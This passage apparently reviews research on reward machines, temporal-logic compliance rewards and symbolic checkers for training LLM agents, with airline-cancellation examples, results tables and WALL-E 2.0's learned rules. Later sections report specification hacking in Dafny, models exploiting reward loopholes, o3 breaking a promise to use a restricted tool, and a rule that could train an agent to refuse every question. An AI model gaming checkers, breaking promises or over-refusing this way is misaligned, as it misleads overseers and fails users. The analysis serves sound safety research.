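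These experiments trained agents on machines and predicates written by experts, not by the LLM. Parac and Ardon tested the LLM separately, and 114 of the 120 machines it wrote were equivalent to the expert versions. Agents could probably be trained on the LLM's machines too, but the experiments don't show this. RM-VLM also needs some labelled recordings to estimate how often the detector is wrong. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, an earlier method, uses labelled recordings to train the detector itself. In the grid world, RM-VLM matched that method's final performance (*Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, 2025) without training the detector on true labels.

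Neural reward machines, which Umili and colleagues introduced in 2024, learn the detector from rewards. A neural network assigns a probability to each predicate, so the machine has a probability of being in each state. If the network gives "confirmed" a probability of 0.7, the machine is in `u1` with probability 0.7 and in `u0` with probability 0.3. The machine then predicts a reward, and training adjusts the network to bring that prediction closer to the actual reward. Training requires a known automaton but no labelled images.

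In *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines*, Dewidar and Umili (2025) made the transitions and rewards learnable as well. Their agents generally earned more reward than agents with recurrent networks, especially on tasks where the agent had to avoid certain objects. Dewidar and Umili still had to specify the number of predicates. The learned predicates also have no names, so anyone inspecting the machine has to work out what each one means.

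### Inferring the machine from traces

Sometimes a reward machine can't be written in advance because nobody knows how the reward depends on history. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) presents Prob-IRM, which infers the machine from the agent's traces, given a predicate detector that may be unreliable. It sorts the traces into goal traces, which should end in the machine's accepting state, dead-end traces, which should end in its rejecting state, and incomplete traces, which should end in neither.

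For "confirm, then cancel", the traces might be:

```
goal:         nothing, nothing, confirmed, cancel
dead end:     nothing, nothing, cancel
incomplete:   nothing, nothing, confirmed
```

An inductive logic programming system, which learns logical rules from examples, then searches for a machine that fits the traces. It minimises the length of the rules plus a penalty for each trace they don't fit, so it may ignore a doubtful trace if fitting it would need complicated rules. The agent trains with this machine until the agent produces a trace that the machine probably doesn't fit, and the system then learns a new machine. Prob-IRM performed about as well as methods with handwritten machines and better than a recurrent network.

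An inferred machine can contain only the distinctions that the environment rewards or punishes. If the outcomes came from τ-bench's final score, both cancellation traces in the earlier table would be goal traces. The shortest machine that fits them would accept any cancellation, whether or not the user had said yes.

*Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (Krug and Neider, 2026) removes the need for a separate detector by using transitions with conditions on the raw state, such as "*x* is at least 5 and less than 6". Its algorithm, LSRM, starts with a one-state machine and compares the rewards the machine predicts with the real ones. When they differ, LSRM stores the trace as a counterexample. A solver then looks for a machine that reproduces every stored reward, trying one state first, then two, and so on. The solver can also find the numbers in the conditions.

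Krug and Neider tested LSRM in a simulated office where a robot had to visit two rooms in order and return to its starting point, for rewards of 1, 2 and 10. On a grid of discrete positions, LSRM learned an equivalent reward machine and the best behaviour. With continuous positions, the room boundaries it learned were off by at most about 0.002, and the robot performed well but not optimally. A standard learner that saw the last 100 positions did poorly in both versions.

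Conditions of this kind suit coordinates, prices and dates. They would be much less useful for a camera image or a customer's message, where no interval of numbers corresponds to "the customer agreed". LSRM also needs its machine to match each reward exactly, which is impossible if the same event earns slightly different amounts at random. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) extends the definition of a reward machine to cover such cases. LSRM also converts the search for a machine into a more computationally demanding problem, as several earlier methods do, according to *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2025).

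### When reward alone teaches an agent to track the task

A reward machine would be unnecessary if agents learned to track a task's hidden state from the final reward. Allchin (2026) tested this in *When Does Reward Teach State?* using automata that the agent could not see. At each step, a symbol chosen by the agent or at random changed the automaton's state. The agent saw the symbols and received a reward of 1 if the automaton finished in an accepting state. Allchin then trained a simple classifier, or probe, to read the automaton's state from the agent's neural network activity.

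In the parity task, the agent had to finish with an even number of 1s. Agents trained with A2C, a weak algorithm, did no better than random play, and the probe found almost no trace of the state. Agents trained with PPO, a stronger algorithm, did better but still learned the state only partially. The network tracked the state perfectly when Allchin trained it on the correct answers, so the network itself was not the obstacle.

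Parity is hard to learn from a final reward because one later random symbol makes odd and even totals equally likely, so the agent's earlier choice has no effect on its average reward. The same problem can affect any permutation automaton, in which no symbol takes two states to the same next state. In a test on 153 random automata, the probe failed for 86 of the 103 permutation automata and 20 of the 50 others. Only two of these 106 failures came with a high reward, so agents rarely did well without learning the state.

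"Confirm, then cancel" is not a permutation automaton, because a yes leads to `u1` from both `u0` and `u1`. Ordinary workflows may often lack this property too. Allchin derived automata from seven real process logs, including loan applications and hospital billing, and none was a permutation automaton. Agents learned all seven automata, but the automata only roughly approximated the workflows, and five had only two states.

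Intermediate rewards can help with the harder tasks. When Allchin used the true automaton to reward each step that improved the chance of success, the probe recovered much more of the parity state. A reward machine can supply such rewards if the automaton is known or can be inferred.

Allchin also ran a preliminary test on Qwen2.5 language models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, training them to identify the hidden state directly. On counting tasks with at least three states, they achieved 48–62% of the possible improvement over guessing after 8 symbols, but only 13–25% after 24. Larger models did no better than smaller ones after 24 symbols. However, the models had to answer without writing out any reasoning, and an agent that can keep a written count might do much better.

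## Training LLM agents with rewards from a symbolic checker

The agents that learned from reward machines in the previous section were mostly small neural networks that moved a figure on a grid or controlled a robot arm. Two experiments from 2026 used symbolic rewards to train language models. In one, a model learned to follow written procedures by calling tools, and half of its reward came from temporal-logic rules. In the other, a model wrote plans for PDDL problems, and its reward came from a plan validator. The tool-using model improved even on procedures it had not practised, but the planning model failed every problem in domains it had not seen.

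### AgentLTL's rules and compliance score

*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) describes a rule language based on temporal logic for finite traces. Developers can use the same rules to score a finished trace, block tool calls before they run, and compute a training reward. If they wrote separate rules for each purpose, an agent might train on one version of a rule and be held to a slightly different one in use.

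AgentLTL records each tool call's name, arguments, result and position in the trace, and its predicates refer to these records. For example, `Before(ask, cancel)` is true if the agent's first call to `ask` comes before its first call to `cancel`, and false if either call is missing. A second cancellation without approval would pass this rule, so developers would need another predicate, `InstanceBefore`, to compare later calls.

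Each rule has a weight, and the compliance score is the share of the total weight that the trace does not violate:

```
compliance = 1 − (weight of violated rules) / (weight of all rules)
```

The weights matter because one mistake can break many rules. If an agent makes an early arithmetic error, every later argument that depends on the result is also wrong. With equal weights, the score could fall almost to zero even though the agent followed the procedure. Elkoussy and Perez therefore sort the rules into six layers and give the lowest weight to rules about computed values.

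Suppose an airline agent should look up a reservation, ask the customer for a yes, cancel the trip and refund the sum of two fares. If the customer has already flown, it should transfer the case to a human. AgentLTL's trace contains only tool calls, so asking has to be a tool call here. On a trip that nobody has flown, the agent looks up the reservation, cancels it, then asks, then pays the refund. With one rule per layer, the result is:

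| Layer | Rule in this example | Weight | Satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Branching | Call `cancel`, not `transfer` | 2.0 | yes |
| 2. Arguments from the prompt | Cancel the reservation the customer named | 1.5 | yes |
| 3. Whole sequence | `lookup`, `ask`, `cancel`, `refund`, in that order | 4.0 | no |
| 4. Order of pairs | `ask` before `cancel` | 3.0 | no |
| 5. Number of calls | Call `cancel` exactly once | 3.0 | yes |
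| 6. Exact arguments | Refund the sum of the two fares | 1.0 | yes |

The rules' weights total 14.5, and the agent violated rules with a combined weight of 7.0, so its compliance is 1 − 7/14.5 = 0.52. If it had followed the right order but refunded the wrong amount, it would have scored 0.93. An airline might consider the wrong refund the worse mistake and would then need different weights.

### Rules that wait until the run ends

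Like ContrAgent, AgentLTL is designed to block a call only if it would permanently violate a rule. This works only for rules that have a "bad prefix", a partial trace that violates the rule whatever the agent does next. A call to `transfer` is a bad prefix for the branching rule above, because no later action can undo the violation.

An unfinished run cannot violate a rule such as "eventually send a receipt", so AgentLTL checks that rule only when the run is over. A second cancellation permanently violates the rule about the number of calls, but an agent that has not cancelled yet may still comply before the run ends.

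### What happened when AgentLTL blocked calls

Elkoussy and Perez tested the rules on twelve procedures, using tools with names like `tool_a` that do simple arithmetic on whole numbers. In one procedure, the agent gets a list of numbers, sends the even ones to one tool and the odd ones to another, and adds up the results. A correct solution takes 2 to 50 tool calls. A program runs each procedure to produce the correct trace, then generates the rules from it.

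Seven models each made 360 runs in each of three settings. In the basic setting, nothing blocked their calls. In the warning setting, AgentLTL blocked a violating call and explained why, but let it through if the agent immediately repeated exactly the same call. In the terminating setting, repeating the call did not override the block, and the run ended after three violations of the same rule.

| Model | Compliance: basic | Warning | Terminating | Accuracy: basic | Warning | Terminating |
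|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 | 32.5% | 30.0% | 27.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 | 50.8% | 91.1% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 | 43.3% | 40.3% | 41.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 | 55.6% | 78.6% | 32.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 | 98.9% | 84.2% | 91.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 | 94.4% | 71.1% | 64.4% |
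| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 | 82.8% | 76.7% | 59.7% |

Warnings improved compliance for five of the seven models, but they also lowered accuracy, the share of correct final answers, for five of the seven. Average accuracy still rose by about 2 points, but only because of large gains by Gemma-4-31B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Elkoussy and Perez describe the terminating setting as the worst for four models, but according to their figures it was the worst for three by compliance and for five by accuracy.

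Blocking can hurt a capable model such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Without a guard, it got 94.4% of the answers right but passed only 15% of the checks on the whole sequence. Elkoussy and Perez observed models sending several calls at once where the procedure lists them one after another. With arithmetic tools, this often doesn't change the answer, so blocking it lowers accuracy without preventing harm. Cancelling a trip before the customer agrees can cause harm, but the score treats both as errors of order.

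The guard also seems to have been stricter than the published definitions. A sequence rule only requires the calls to appear in the right order somewhere in the trace, so an agent that started badly could still satisfy it by repeating the steps in order. An agent can likewise always satisfy a rule about arguments from the prompt by making the correct call later. Neither rule has a bad prefix, yet these two layers caused about 92% of the interventions. Some of the lost accuracy may come from blocking calls that the published rules still allowed.

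### How GRPO uses the reward

For training, Elkoussy and Perez combined the compliance score with two other terms:

```
reward = 0.5 × compliance + 0.25 × answer + 0.25 × closeness
```

The answer term is 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format and 0 otherwise. The closeness of the agent's trace to the correct one is e^(−*d*), where *d* is the weighted number of edits needed to turn one into the other. A wrong argument adds 0.5 to *d*, and a missing, extra or wrong call adds 1.

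The airline agent that cancelled before asking is two edits away from the correct trace, so its closeness is e^(−2) = 0.14. If it reports the right refund, its reward is 0.5 × 0.52 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.14 = 0.54, compared with 1 for the correct trace.

The training method was group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, an MIT thesis, explains in detail. The model attempts the same task several times, and a program computes a reward for each attempt. GRPO then calculates an advantage, which measures how much better or worse an attempt was than the rest of its group:

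```
advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation
```

Training makes the text of attempts more probable if their advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative, and limits how far one update can go. PPO, an older method, needs a second neural network to predict the final reward from an unfinished attempt. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead of this prediction.

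Here is a group of four attempts at the airline task. The last two columns show what would happen if the program only distinguished perfect traces from all others.

| Attempt | Reward | Advantage | Pass/fail reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the procedure | 1.00 | +1.4 | 1 | +1.7 |
| Cancels before asking | 0.54 | 0.0 | 0 | −0.6 |
| Cancels before asking | 0.54 | 0.0 | 0 | −0.6 |
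| Stops after the lookup, reports a wrong refund | 0.04 | −1.4 | 0 | −0.6 |

The model learns from the detailed reward that stopping after the lookup is the worst of these attempts, whereas pass/fail rewards show only that three of them failed.

If all attempts in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. With pass/fail rewards, a group is therefore useful only if it contains both a success and a failure. Tan gives the probability of this as 1 − *p*^*K* − (1 − *p*)^*K*, where *K* is the number of attempts and *p* is the probability that each one succeeds. With eight attempts, 99% of groups are useful if the chance of success is 50%, but only 15% are if it is 2%. Partial credit helps on hard tasks because failed attempts can still earn different rewards.

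GRPO gives every step of an attempt the same advantage, even when an agent looks up the right reservation and then cancels too early. A reward machine can give each transition its own reward.

### Results of AgentLTL's training

Elkoussy and Perez trained Qwen3-4B, a fairly small model, on 300 examples from 15 simplified procedures. Most of the procedures involved three to seven calls to a pool of four tools. The model attempted each example 16 times, for a total of 4,800 attempts.

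| Test | Tasks | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Compliance before | Compliance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained patterns, new numbers | 83 | 4.8% | 67.5% | 0.564 | 0.850 |
| Trained patterns, extra calls | 100 | 12.0% | 46.0% | 0.619 | 0.769 |
| Two unseen patterns | 39 | 7.7% | 46.2% | 0.628 | 0.803 |
| Trained patterns, new tool names | 39 | 23.1% | 61.5% | 0.647 | 0.772 |
| Full benchmark | 360 | 13.4% | 57.2% | 0.562 | 0.775 |

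On the unseen patterns, accuracy rose by 38.5 percentage points, from 3 correct answers out of 39 to 18, and compliance rose by 17.5 points. Accuracy rose by almost the same amount when the tools had unfamiliar names, such as `verify_checksum` instead of `tool_a`, so the model had not simply memorised which names follow which. However, the unseen patterns were a loop and a series of branches, and the training procedures contained simpler loops and branches.

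The full benchmark is a harder test of transfer, with longer prompts and procedures and up to eight tools. Accuracy rose by 43.8 points and compliance by 21.3. The "no-coverage" group resembles nothing in the training data. Its accuracy rose from 13.3% to 46.7%, which Elkoussy and Perez consider the strongest evidence that the model learned a general skill. But the group consists of a single procedure, in which the agent explores a graph level by level, so the gain amounts to about 10 more correct runs out of 30. On another procedure, which combines nested loops with branches, accuracy was still 0% after training.

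Training cut the average number of tool calls on the full benchmark from 50.5 to 9.1. The untrained model often cycled through tools without making progress, which also broke many order rules, so compliance rose partly because the trained model stopped doing this. Correct solutions take roughly 10 to 30 calls at the third of five difficulty levels and more at the top two. With an average of 9.1, the trained model probably solved mainly shorter tasks or did some of the arithmetic without the tools.

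After training, the model's correct answers on one simplified procedure with a nested loop fell from six out of seven to one out of seven. Elkoussy and Perez attribute the earlier success to very short traces that satisfied permissive rules without carrying out the loop. Such traces could explain the high compliance score, but not how the model got the answers right.

This training used all three reward terms, so the results do not show how much the temporal-logic rules contributed. The closeness term is especially informative because it compares the agent with a complete correct solution, which a company with only a policy document would not have for most requests.

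### Rewards from a plan validator

*On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (Belcamino, Attolino et al., 2026) tests whether a language model can learn to plan in general or only in the domains it has practised. The model is Qwen3-1.7B, which is less than half the size of the AgentLTL model. It receives a description of the domain and the problem, then writes the whole plan at once. The data consist of 40,000 PDDL problems with solutions from a conventional planner. There are 4,000 problems from each of ten domains, such as stacking blocks, ferrying cars and parking.

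In the basic version, the model learned by imitating the planner's solutions, without a symbolic reward. After three passes through the data, 82.9% of its plans for new problems in the ten domains were valid.

For the version with a symbolic reward, Belcamino and colleagues started from a model that had made one pass through the solutions in a more compact notation. They then trained it with GRPO for one more pass. For each problem, the model wrote three plans, and VAL, a standard program for validating plans, determined the reward:

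| Result of validation | Reward |
|---|---|
| Valid plan that reaches the goal | +1.0 |
| Every action possible, but the goal not reached | +0.1 |
| An action whose preconditions are false | −0.1 |
| Syntax error or other failure | 0.0 |

VAL accepts any plan that works, so the model does not have to reproduce the planner's solution. Oddly, a plan with one impossible action earns a lower reward than text that VAL cannot read.

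The share of valid plans rose from 51.9% to 80.1% halfway through this training, then fell to 78.1% by the end. Three passes of imitation in the same compact notation reached only 72.2%. These figures are averages across different kinds of problems. The model trained with rewards did far better than the model trained by imitation at stacking blocks (92% against 4%) but far worse at parking (14% against 62%). One pass with rewards took about five times as long as one pass of imitation.

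Belcamino and colleagues then gave every version of the model 500 problems from two new domains, Rover and Briefcase. No version produced a valid plan. The plans were mostly well formed and broke few preconditions, but they looped or wandered without approaching the goal. Models trained only by imitation failed in the same way, so the reward of 0.1 for a harmless but useless plan probably wasn't the cause.

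### What the contrast supports

The planning models scored 0% on the new domains whether they were trained with or without a validator, so the validator's reward did not cause the failure to transfer. It failed to add an ability that imitation had not provided either. The experiments therefore don't support the conclusion that detailed rewards from temporal logic teach general skills while rewards from a plan validator do not.

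The tasks also differ. AgentLTL's prompts spell out the procedure the model must follow, and the model sees the result of each call before making the next. The planning model has to find the procedure itself and gets no feedback until the plan is complete. AgentLTL's unseen patterns rearrange familiar steps and use familiar tools, while Rover and Briefcase have their own actions, predicates and goals. The AgentLTL model could already solve a few of the new tasks before training, so GRPO had some existing ability to reinforce. Belcamino and colleagues had to begin with imitation because their original model almost never earned a reward.

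According to both studies, a symbolic checker can improve performance on tasks similar to those in training without a person judging each attempt. For an airline agent, learning to ask before cancelling seems closer to AgentLTL's task than to planning in a new domain, because the policy document already states the procedure. It is less certain whether this behavior would carry over to a different company's rules. To isolate the effect of the symbolic reward, researchers would have to train the same model on the same tasks with and without it, then test both versions on procedures that share no steps with the training data.

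### Programs that satisfy a weak specification

An agent might earn a much higher reward and still not behave as the developers wanted. Training teaches it to satisfy the checker, which applies only the rules it has. In the airline example, the rule requires a call to `ask` before a call to `cancel`, so an agent that asks, is told "no" and cancels anyway would still get a compliance score of 1. The developers could add a rule about the customer's answer, but they would first have to notice that it was missing.

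Tan found gaps like this when training Qwen2.5-7B to write programs in Dafny. A Dafny program comes with a specification that its result must satisfy, and a verifier tries to prove that the code meets it for every input. Verified programs earned a reward of 1, programs that only compiled earned 0.1, and everything else earned 0. Tan's software also rejected any program that changed the specification or switched off verification. During training, the average reward on separate test problems rose from 2.2% to 58.1% of the maximum.

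Tan then read some of the programs. One task, about packing cowbells into boxes, had a specification that only required the result to be zero or more. The model's solution was:

```
result := 0;
```

The verifier correctly accepted this. In another task, the specification included a helper function that already computed the answer, so the model just called it. Tan calls such solutions specification hacking. The model had found the easiest program that met the stated requirements, without tampering with anything.

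These examples come from five test problems whose outputs Tan logged during training, so they can't be used to estimate how much of the 58.1% came from specification hacking. To get a better measure, Tan had Claude Opus 4.5 rate a larger set of 2,334 Dafny tasks on difficulty, how faithfully the specification matched the description, and how much of the solution the specification gave away. Of these, 1,149 tasks passed. On the tasks that passed, the average test reward for single attempts peaked at 24.7% and ended at 9.7%. The filter removed easy tasks as well as flawed ones, so specification hacking accounts for only part of the difference.

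Tan later trained a 30-billion-parameter model that could make up to four attempts at each task and see the verifier's error messages between attempts. The share of tasks it solved rose from 5.4% to 31.1%. The thesis's abstract gives the improvement as "from 9.7% to 31.1%", but 9.7% is the figure for the smaller model with one attempt. The error messages contributed little directly, since 87 of the 90 successful runs in the test logs succeeded on the first attempt.

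In other experiments, the training environment contains deliberate loopholes. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports on four games with different flaws, such as a misleading measure of success or a reward the model could tamper with. Models often learned to exploit the flaws without being told to.

### Reward-seeking

A better specification would have prevented the cowbell solution, but reward-seeking is a deeper worry that applies even if the rules are perfect. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. The grader may be a program, a learned judge or a monitor.

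Two airline agents might ask a customer to confirm for different reasons, one because the customer should decide and the other because the checker rewards asking. During training, both produce the same traces and earn the same rewards. GRPO computes advantages from rewards alone, so it cannot favour either agent. Their behaviour would differ only if they believed that there was no checker, or that the checker rewarded something else.

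Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what models believed about the grader by training two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards completing the task and a company leadership that wants honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. In the test, the model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it could not complete its task without that tool.

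The models were versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in one training run, which included no safety training. Honesty depended far more on what the model had learned about the grader in a late version than in an early one. The late version broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards completing the task, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For the early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. In tests of coding style, where neither option was better, the models also became more likely during training to follow the grader's preference over that of users or developers, though the increase varied between tests.

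o3's training did not use temporal-logic rules, so its relevance to AgentLTL is indirect. But o3 learned from automated graders, and Højmark and colleagues give a general reason to expect the effect. Working out what the grader rewards earns high rewards in many environments, so varied training may favour this strategy over habits that work in only one. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, which researchers could use to test arguments like this one quantitatively. If the argument is right, training on many different procedures, which probably helps an agent transfer its skills, could also encourage it to look for the checker.

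*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a replication attempt, compared versions of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after training with automatically checked rewards, and did not find that the training produced reward-seeking. This was a course project on one model. The result suggests that such training does not always produce reward-seeking, but the effect could still depend on the model or the amount of training.

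### Replies to the objection

The strongest argument for symbolic rewards is that people can read the rules, which makes specification hacking easier to catch. A developer can test a Dafny specification by submitting `result := 0` and seeing whether it verifies. Finding the equivalent weakness in a learned judge would be much harder. Tan's filtering shows that such weaknesses can be repaired, but also that repairing them makes training harder. Without the easy rewards, more groups consist entirely of failures, which give GRPO no training signal. Tan suggests starting with tasks that the model sometimes solves and moving on to harder ones as it improves.

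Elkoussy and Perez argue that their model did not game the rules, because its accuracy and its closeness to the correct trace improved along with its compliance. This is good evidence against one kind of gaming, in which the agent follows the rules but gets the wrong answer. But accuracy and closeness were also part of the reward, so the improvement does not show that the model would behave well when it isn't rewarded for doing so. The rules also came from correct solutions, so they had little room to differ from the intended behavior.

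Their separate study of questions about software projects shows that an answer can pass a sensible rule without being correct. The rule required every file or function named in an answer to appear in a file the agent had read, so "I don't know" passes because it names none. When a stricter prompt told models to answer only from what they had read, the share of Gemma-4-31B's answers that passed rose from 1.6% to 13.1%, but only 3.4% both passed and were correct. Elkoussy and Perez did not train on this rule. An agent trained on it could learn to refuse every question, unless another term in the reward function rewarded correct answers.

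For reward flaws that developers cannot remove, Højmark and colleagues mention inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt explicitly permits the behaviour the flaw encourages. A model that exploits the flaw is then following instructions, so it has less reason to learn to defy them. They consider this a partial remedy, since such models can still generalise badly. In a shorter account of their study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), they recommend testing for reward-seeking at several points during training, because a model that behaves well for the wrong reason may look fine at the end.

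Developers can also keep the checker running after training, as a guard that examines every cancellation. The airline then gets the same protection whether the agent learned to get the customer's consent or only to satisfy the checker, and training mainly reduces how often the guard has to intervene. AgentLTL's trained model still needs a guard, since its average compliance on the full benchmark was only 0.775. But a guard cannot enforce "eventually send a receipt" before the run ends, or requirements that nobody has turned into rules. In those cases the airline depends on what the agent learned, so reward-seeking would do the most damage there.

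## How WALL-E 2.0 learns rules from its own mistaken predictions

LEANGUARD's rules came from policy documents, and AgentLTL's came from correct solutions. An agent in an unfamiliar environment may have neither, but it can learn from what happens when it acts. *WALL-E 2.0* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that predicts the result of each action, finds its mistaken predictions and writes short Python programs to correct them. It then uses those programs to check its later actions.

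WALL-E 2.0 uses an LLM both as the agent, which proposes an action, and as the world model, which predicts what the action will do. Other systems write the whole world model as a program, but WALL-E 2.0 keeps the LLM's predictions and corrects only the wrong ones, without retraining the LLM. The LLM has already learned a lot about the world, such as that mining usually takes a tool, so a few rules may be enough to correct its mistakes.

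### The learning loop

The loop has six steps:

1. **Predict.** The LLM predicts whether the proposed action will succeed or fail. It doesn't have to predict the whole next observation, because most of that follows from success or failure. If the agent succeeds in placing a table, for example, there is one more table and less material.
2. **Act.** The agent carries out the action and sees the result.
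3. **Compare.** A program sorts the predictions into correct and mistaken ones.
4. **Induce.** The LLM reads the recent results and writes action rules in English, such as "crafting fails if there is no table nearby". It also builds a knowledge graph, a network of facts about what each item requires or consumes. A scene graph records the places and objects the agent has seen, including those now out of view.
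5. **Translate.** The LLM turns this knowledge into Python functions. Each function takes the current observation and a proposed action, and returns a verdict, an explanation and a suggestion.
6. **Prune.** A program removes functions that are wrong or unnecessary.

The first version, *WALL-E* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), learned action rules but no graphs. In Minecraft, its success rate was 15–30% higher than those of earlier agents.

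The prompt in step 4 covers only conditions under which an action fails. Such rules can correct the LLM when it wrongly predicts that an action will succeed, but not when it wrongly predicts a failure, for example in a world where the agent can mine diamonds with its bare hands.

### Choosing which rules to keep

Pruning starts by testing each function on the recorded actions. If a function's condition applies and its verdict is wrong, the program deletes it. The program then looks for a small set of the remaining rules that corrects as many of the LLM's mistakes as possible, which is known as a maximum-coverage problem. It solves this greedily, by repeatedly adding the rule with the largest gain:

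```
gain = number of mistakes this rule corrects
       that no chosen rule corrects yet
```

Suppose the LLM wrongly predicted success six times. In mistakes 1 and 2, the agent tried to make a pickaxe with no table nearby, and in 3 and 4 it tried to make a sword with no table nearby. In mistake 5 it had a table but lacked the materials for a pickaxe, and in 6 it lacked the materials for a sword. Four rules are available:

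| Rule | Corrects | Gain, round 1 | Gain, round 2 | Gain, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: crafting fails without a table | 1, 2, 3, 4 | **4** | – | – |
| B: making a pickaxe fails without a table or materials | 1, 2, 5 | 3 | **1** | – |
| C: making a sword fails without a table or materials | 3, 4, 6 | 3 | 1 | **1** |
| D: making a pickaxe fails without a table | 1, 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The program chooses A first. B and C then tie, so it takes B next and C in the third round. These three rules correct all six mistakes, so the program leaves out D.

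The greedy method is fast but doesn't always find the smallest set. Rules B and C would have been enough here, but with a limit of two rules, the program would have chosen A and B and missed mistake 6. The method also drops rules that only confirm what the LLM already predicts correctly, so the remaining rules don't describe the environment completely, and a different LLM might need different ones.

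Deleting a rule after one wrong prediction works only if actions have predictable results. In Mars, the test environment described below, gathering resources at night often fails because monsters attack, but sometimes succeeds. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't represent this randomness and usually treats such actions as failures. *One Life to Learn* presents OneLife, a later system that learns symbolic models of environments with random outcomes.

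### How the rules control a crafting action

WALL-E 2.0 chooses actions with a form of model-predictive control. The classical version uses a model to search for the best sequence of actions over the next few steps, carries out the first action, and then searches again. WALL-E 2.0 replaces most of this search with proposals from the LLM. In the experiments, it looked only one step ahead, so the world model mainly checked proposed actions rather than planning sequences of them.

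One of the learned functions for crafting looks roughly like this:

```
def check_make(state, action, knowledge_graph):
    if action.name != "make":
        return True, "", ""
    if "table" not in state.near_objects:
        return False, "no table nearby", "move closer to a table"
    for item, amount in knowledge_graph[action.tool]:
        if state.inventory[item] < amount:
            return False, "not enough " + item, "collect more " + item
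    return True, "", ""
```

Suppose the agent has one piece of wood, the amount the knowledge graph lists for a wooden pickaxe. There is no table nearby, but the scene graph includes one further north.

| Proposed action | LLM's prediction | Code's verdict | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a wooden pickaxe | Success | Failure: no table nearby | Agent gets advice and tries again |
| Make a wooden sword | Success | Failure: no table nearby | Agent gets advice and tries again |
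| Explore north | Success | No objection | Action runs |
| Make a wooden pickaxe, now beside the table | Success | No objection | Action runs |

In the first two rows, the code overrides the LLM's prediction. The agent then receives the explanation and suggestion, and proposes another action. The last action could still fail, because some test worlds also require a furnace to make wooden tools. That failure would be a new mistaken prediction, from which the LLM could learn a rule about furnaces.

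The agent can revise its proposal only a limited number of times, after which its last proposal runs even if the code has rejected it. LEANGUARD would never let a rejected action run. In a game, a failed attempt usually does little harm and may reveal that a rule is wrong. An airline could not let an agent cancel a trip just because the agent had run out of permitted alternatives.

The printed rules also contain errors that a strict guard would enforce. One rule requires the agent to have the materials for any object it places, but its Python version checks whether the object itself is in the inventory. Agents in this game build tables on the spot and never carry them, so the function would reject every attempt to place a table. One successful attempt in the data should have been enough to delete the function.

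Another rule forbids placing a second table when one is already in sight. This is sensible advice, but it doesn't describe what the environment allows. The PDDL description of cancelling a trip contained the same confusion between what an action does and what an agent should do.

Some functions also query the LLM while they run. For example, one queries the LLM for the materials a tool requires, so its result still depends on the LLM's memory. Code rules could provide the "formal guarantees" that Zhou and colleagues say they allow only if the rules were correct and always enforced.

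### The Mars experiment

The main test environment is Mars (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2024). It modifies Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game similar to Minecraft, so that familiar knowledge can be wrong. The agent sees a small part of a 64 × 64 grid and tries to unlock 22 achievements, such as collecting coal or making an iron sword.

Besides the default world, the test used seven worlds with changes to terrain, survival or task dependencies, separately or in combination. Terrain changes affect where things are and what the agent can walk on, so lava may be safe. Survival changes affect creatures and food, so cows may attack. Changes to task dependencies affect how the agent obtains and uses materials. For example, mining stone may produce diamonds, and a table may require two of them.

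The agent earns 1 point of reward for each achievement it unlocks, and gains or loses 0.1 for each point of health. A separate score gives more weight to rare achievements:

```
score = exp( average of ln(1 + s) ) − 1
```

Here *s* is the success rate for one achievement, as a percentage. An agent that unlocks every achievement half the time scores 50%. An agent that always unlocks the same 11 and never the other 11 has the same average success rate but scores only 9%.

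WALL-E 2.0 learned for five episodes in each world and then made nine test runs. The strongest earlier LLM method was induction from reflection (IfR), in which the LLM also writes rules but reads them in its prompt instead of running them as code. DreamerV3 is a reinforcement learning system that trains a neural world model. The table gives average rewards.

| World | IfR | WALL-E 1.0 | WALL-E 2.0 | DreamerV3 |
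|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 9.0 | 9.4 | 9.5 | 11.5 |
| Terrain | 8.0 | 9.8 | 10.7 | 9.3 |
| Survival | 7.7 | 10.5 | 13.8 | 8.6 |
| Task dependencies | 5.6 | 3.9 | 6.4 | 8.8 |
| Terrain and survival | 6.8 | 4.1 | 5.5 | 7.1 |
| Terrain and tasks | 6.9 | 3.1 | 5.8 | 6.6 |
| Survival and tasks | 3.3 | 3.6 | 3.2 | 9.6 |
| All three | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 5.1 |
| Average of the seven altered worlds | 5.5 | 5.1 | 6.7 | 7.9 |

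DreamerV3 had the highest average reward, but it trained for a million steps in each world, while WALL-E 2.0 used 5,600. DreamerV3 also started without the general knowledge that an LLM gets from its training text, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of learning rules.

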